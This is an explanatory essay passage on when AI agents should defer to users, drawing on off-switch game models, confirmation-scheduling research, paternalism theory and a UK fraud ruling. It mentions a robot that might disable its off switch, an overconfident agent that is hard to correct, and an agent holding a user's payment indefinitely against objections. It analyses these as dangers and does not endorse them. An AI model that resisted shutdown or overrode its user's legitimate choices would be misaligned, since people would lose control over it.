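Deferring to the user gains only £3.20, and deferring to the coin-flipper loses £20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result: a robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the human's choices more reliably reflect what is good for them. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

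An agent should still stop when its user tells it to, because it loses little by obeying a "no". The model also shows that a robot overconfident about what the human wants will be hard to correct, and an agent can easily overrate its own judgment. When a user's "yes" is weak evidence, the agent can hold the payment while it looks for better evidence.

The unreliable human in the model makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, whereas a fraud victim may be most confident about the largest payment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide. An agent that calls the supplier should therefore let the user cancel at any point.

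*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the machine know different things. If the machine's observations add nothing to the human's, the machine can always defer. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the machine's, the machine gains nothing by deferring.

Often each side knows something the other doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, only the human knows which version of an operating system a computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version its file-deleting code is written for. Code for the old version does little harm on the new one, but code for the new version crashes the old one. The assistant does best when it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. This policy has an average value of 1.75, compared with 1 if it always asks. In this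 version of the game, the assistant and the human can't share what they know, whereas an agent can usually tell the employee what it has found.

Similarly, an agent that has read the same email as the employee gains nothing by deferring to the employee about the bank account, but it should still defer to them about which invoice they want.

### How often to ask for confirmation

In a long task, an agent also has to decide when to ask. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, modeled this as a problem of saving time. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Checking every step takes too long, but a user who checks only at the end may have to search through every step for the first error and then wait while the agent redoes the rest.

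The model estimates the time needed to confirm, find an error, correct it and redo the work, then works backwards from the last step to find the quickest schedule. In a five-step example, the first two steps are 70% reliable and the others 85 to 90%. Once the user has approved step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the user reviews steps 4 and 5 together.

In an experiment with 48 people, this schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. It reduced time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when the error came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so users of a more reliable agent might find the same checks less worthwhile.

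The model assumes that users can tell right from wrong when they look, and time is the only downside it counts. It suits a case where a shopping agent has put the wrong item in the basket and the user can see the mistake. But if the employee believes the forged email, checking after every step would only produce five approvals of the same false account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems.

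### Is it paternalistic to go past the user?

An adult who gives an instruction may resent an agent that checks it with somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines acting paternalistically as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because the interference is supposed to be good for them.

Calling the supplier about the invoice doesn't meet the third condition, because the call protects the company's money and the supplier's income. If a user has asked the agent to call their sister before any large transfer, that call doesn't meet the second condition, because the user has consented to it. The objection is strongest when the agent interferes with a choice that affects only the user, such as how to spend their own savings.

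Even then, it matters whether the agent doubts the user's facts or their values. In John Stuart Mill's example, a person is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn them in a language they understand. A soft paternalist would hold them back only long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, then let them cross if they know and still want to. An agent can likewise pause a transfer to tell the user that the "investment firm" isn't on the official register. But it shouldn't block a transfer for a legitimate investment just because it thinks the investment is foolish. A model specification in *SIGMA* (2026) takes a similar approach, which is to make the risks clear and then respect the person's choice.

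Fraud makes this harder, because a victim may hear the warning and still believe the criminal, which leaves it unclear whether they are making an informed choice. A longer hold could protect them. But if the agent treats every disagreement as proof of deception, no objection from the user can end the hold. A fixed time limit and evidence that the user can check for themselves would reduce that danger.

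English law treats people who spend their own money differently from people who handle someone else's. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court distinguished Fiona Philipp, who had authorized the payments herself, from a customer whose representative gives the instruction. If the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the representative is defrauding the customer, it must check with the customer before paying.

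An employee who spends a company's money is in the representative's position. Because the money is the company's, an agent with good grounds for suspicion doesn't bypass the person entitled to decide when it asks the company. The ruling is about banks, but its reasoning applies equally to an agent that the company provides.

An effect on other people doesn't always justify intervening, since almost any choice affects somebody. A user's expensive holiday, for example, leaves less money for their children. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, as well as whether it falls on others. The agent has a much better reason to intervene when someone else would lose their own money than when a relative would merely disapprove.

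Consulting someone can also wrong the user without being paternalistic. An agent that asks the manager about the employee's Thursday interview may be protecting the employer's interests, not the employee's, but it still reveals the employee's secret. The agent could have read the company's leave policy instead.
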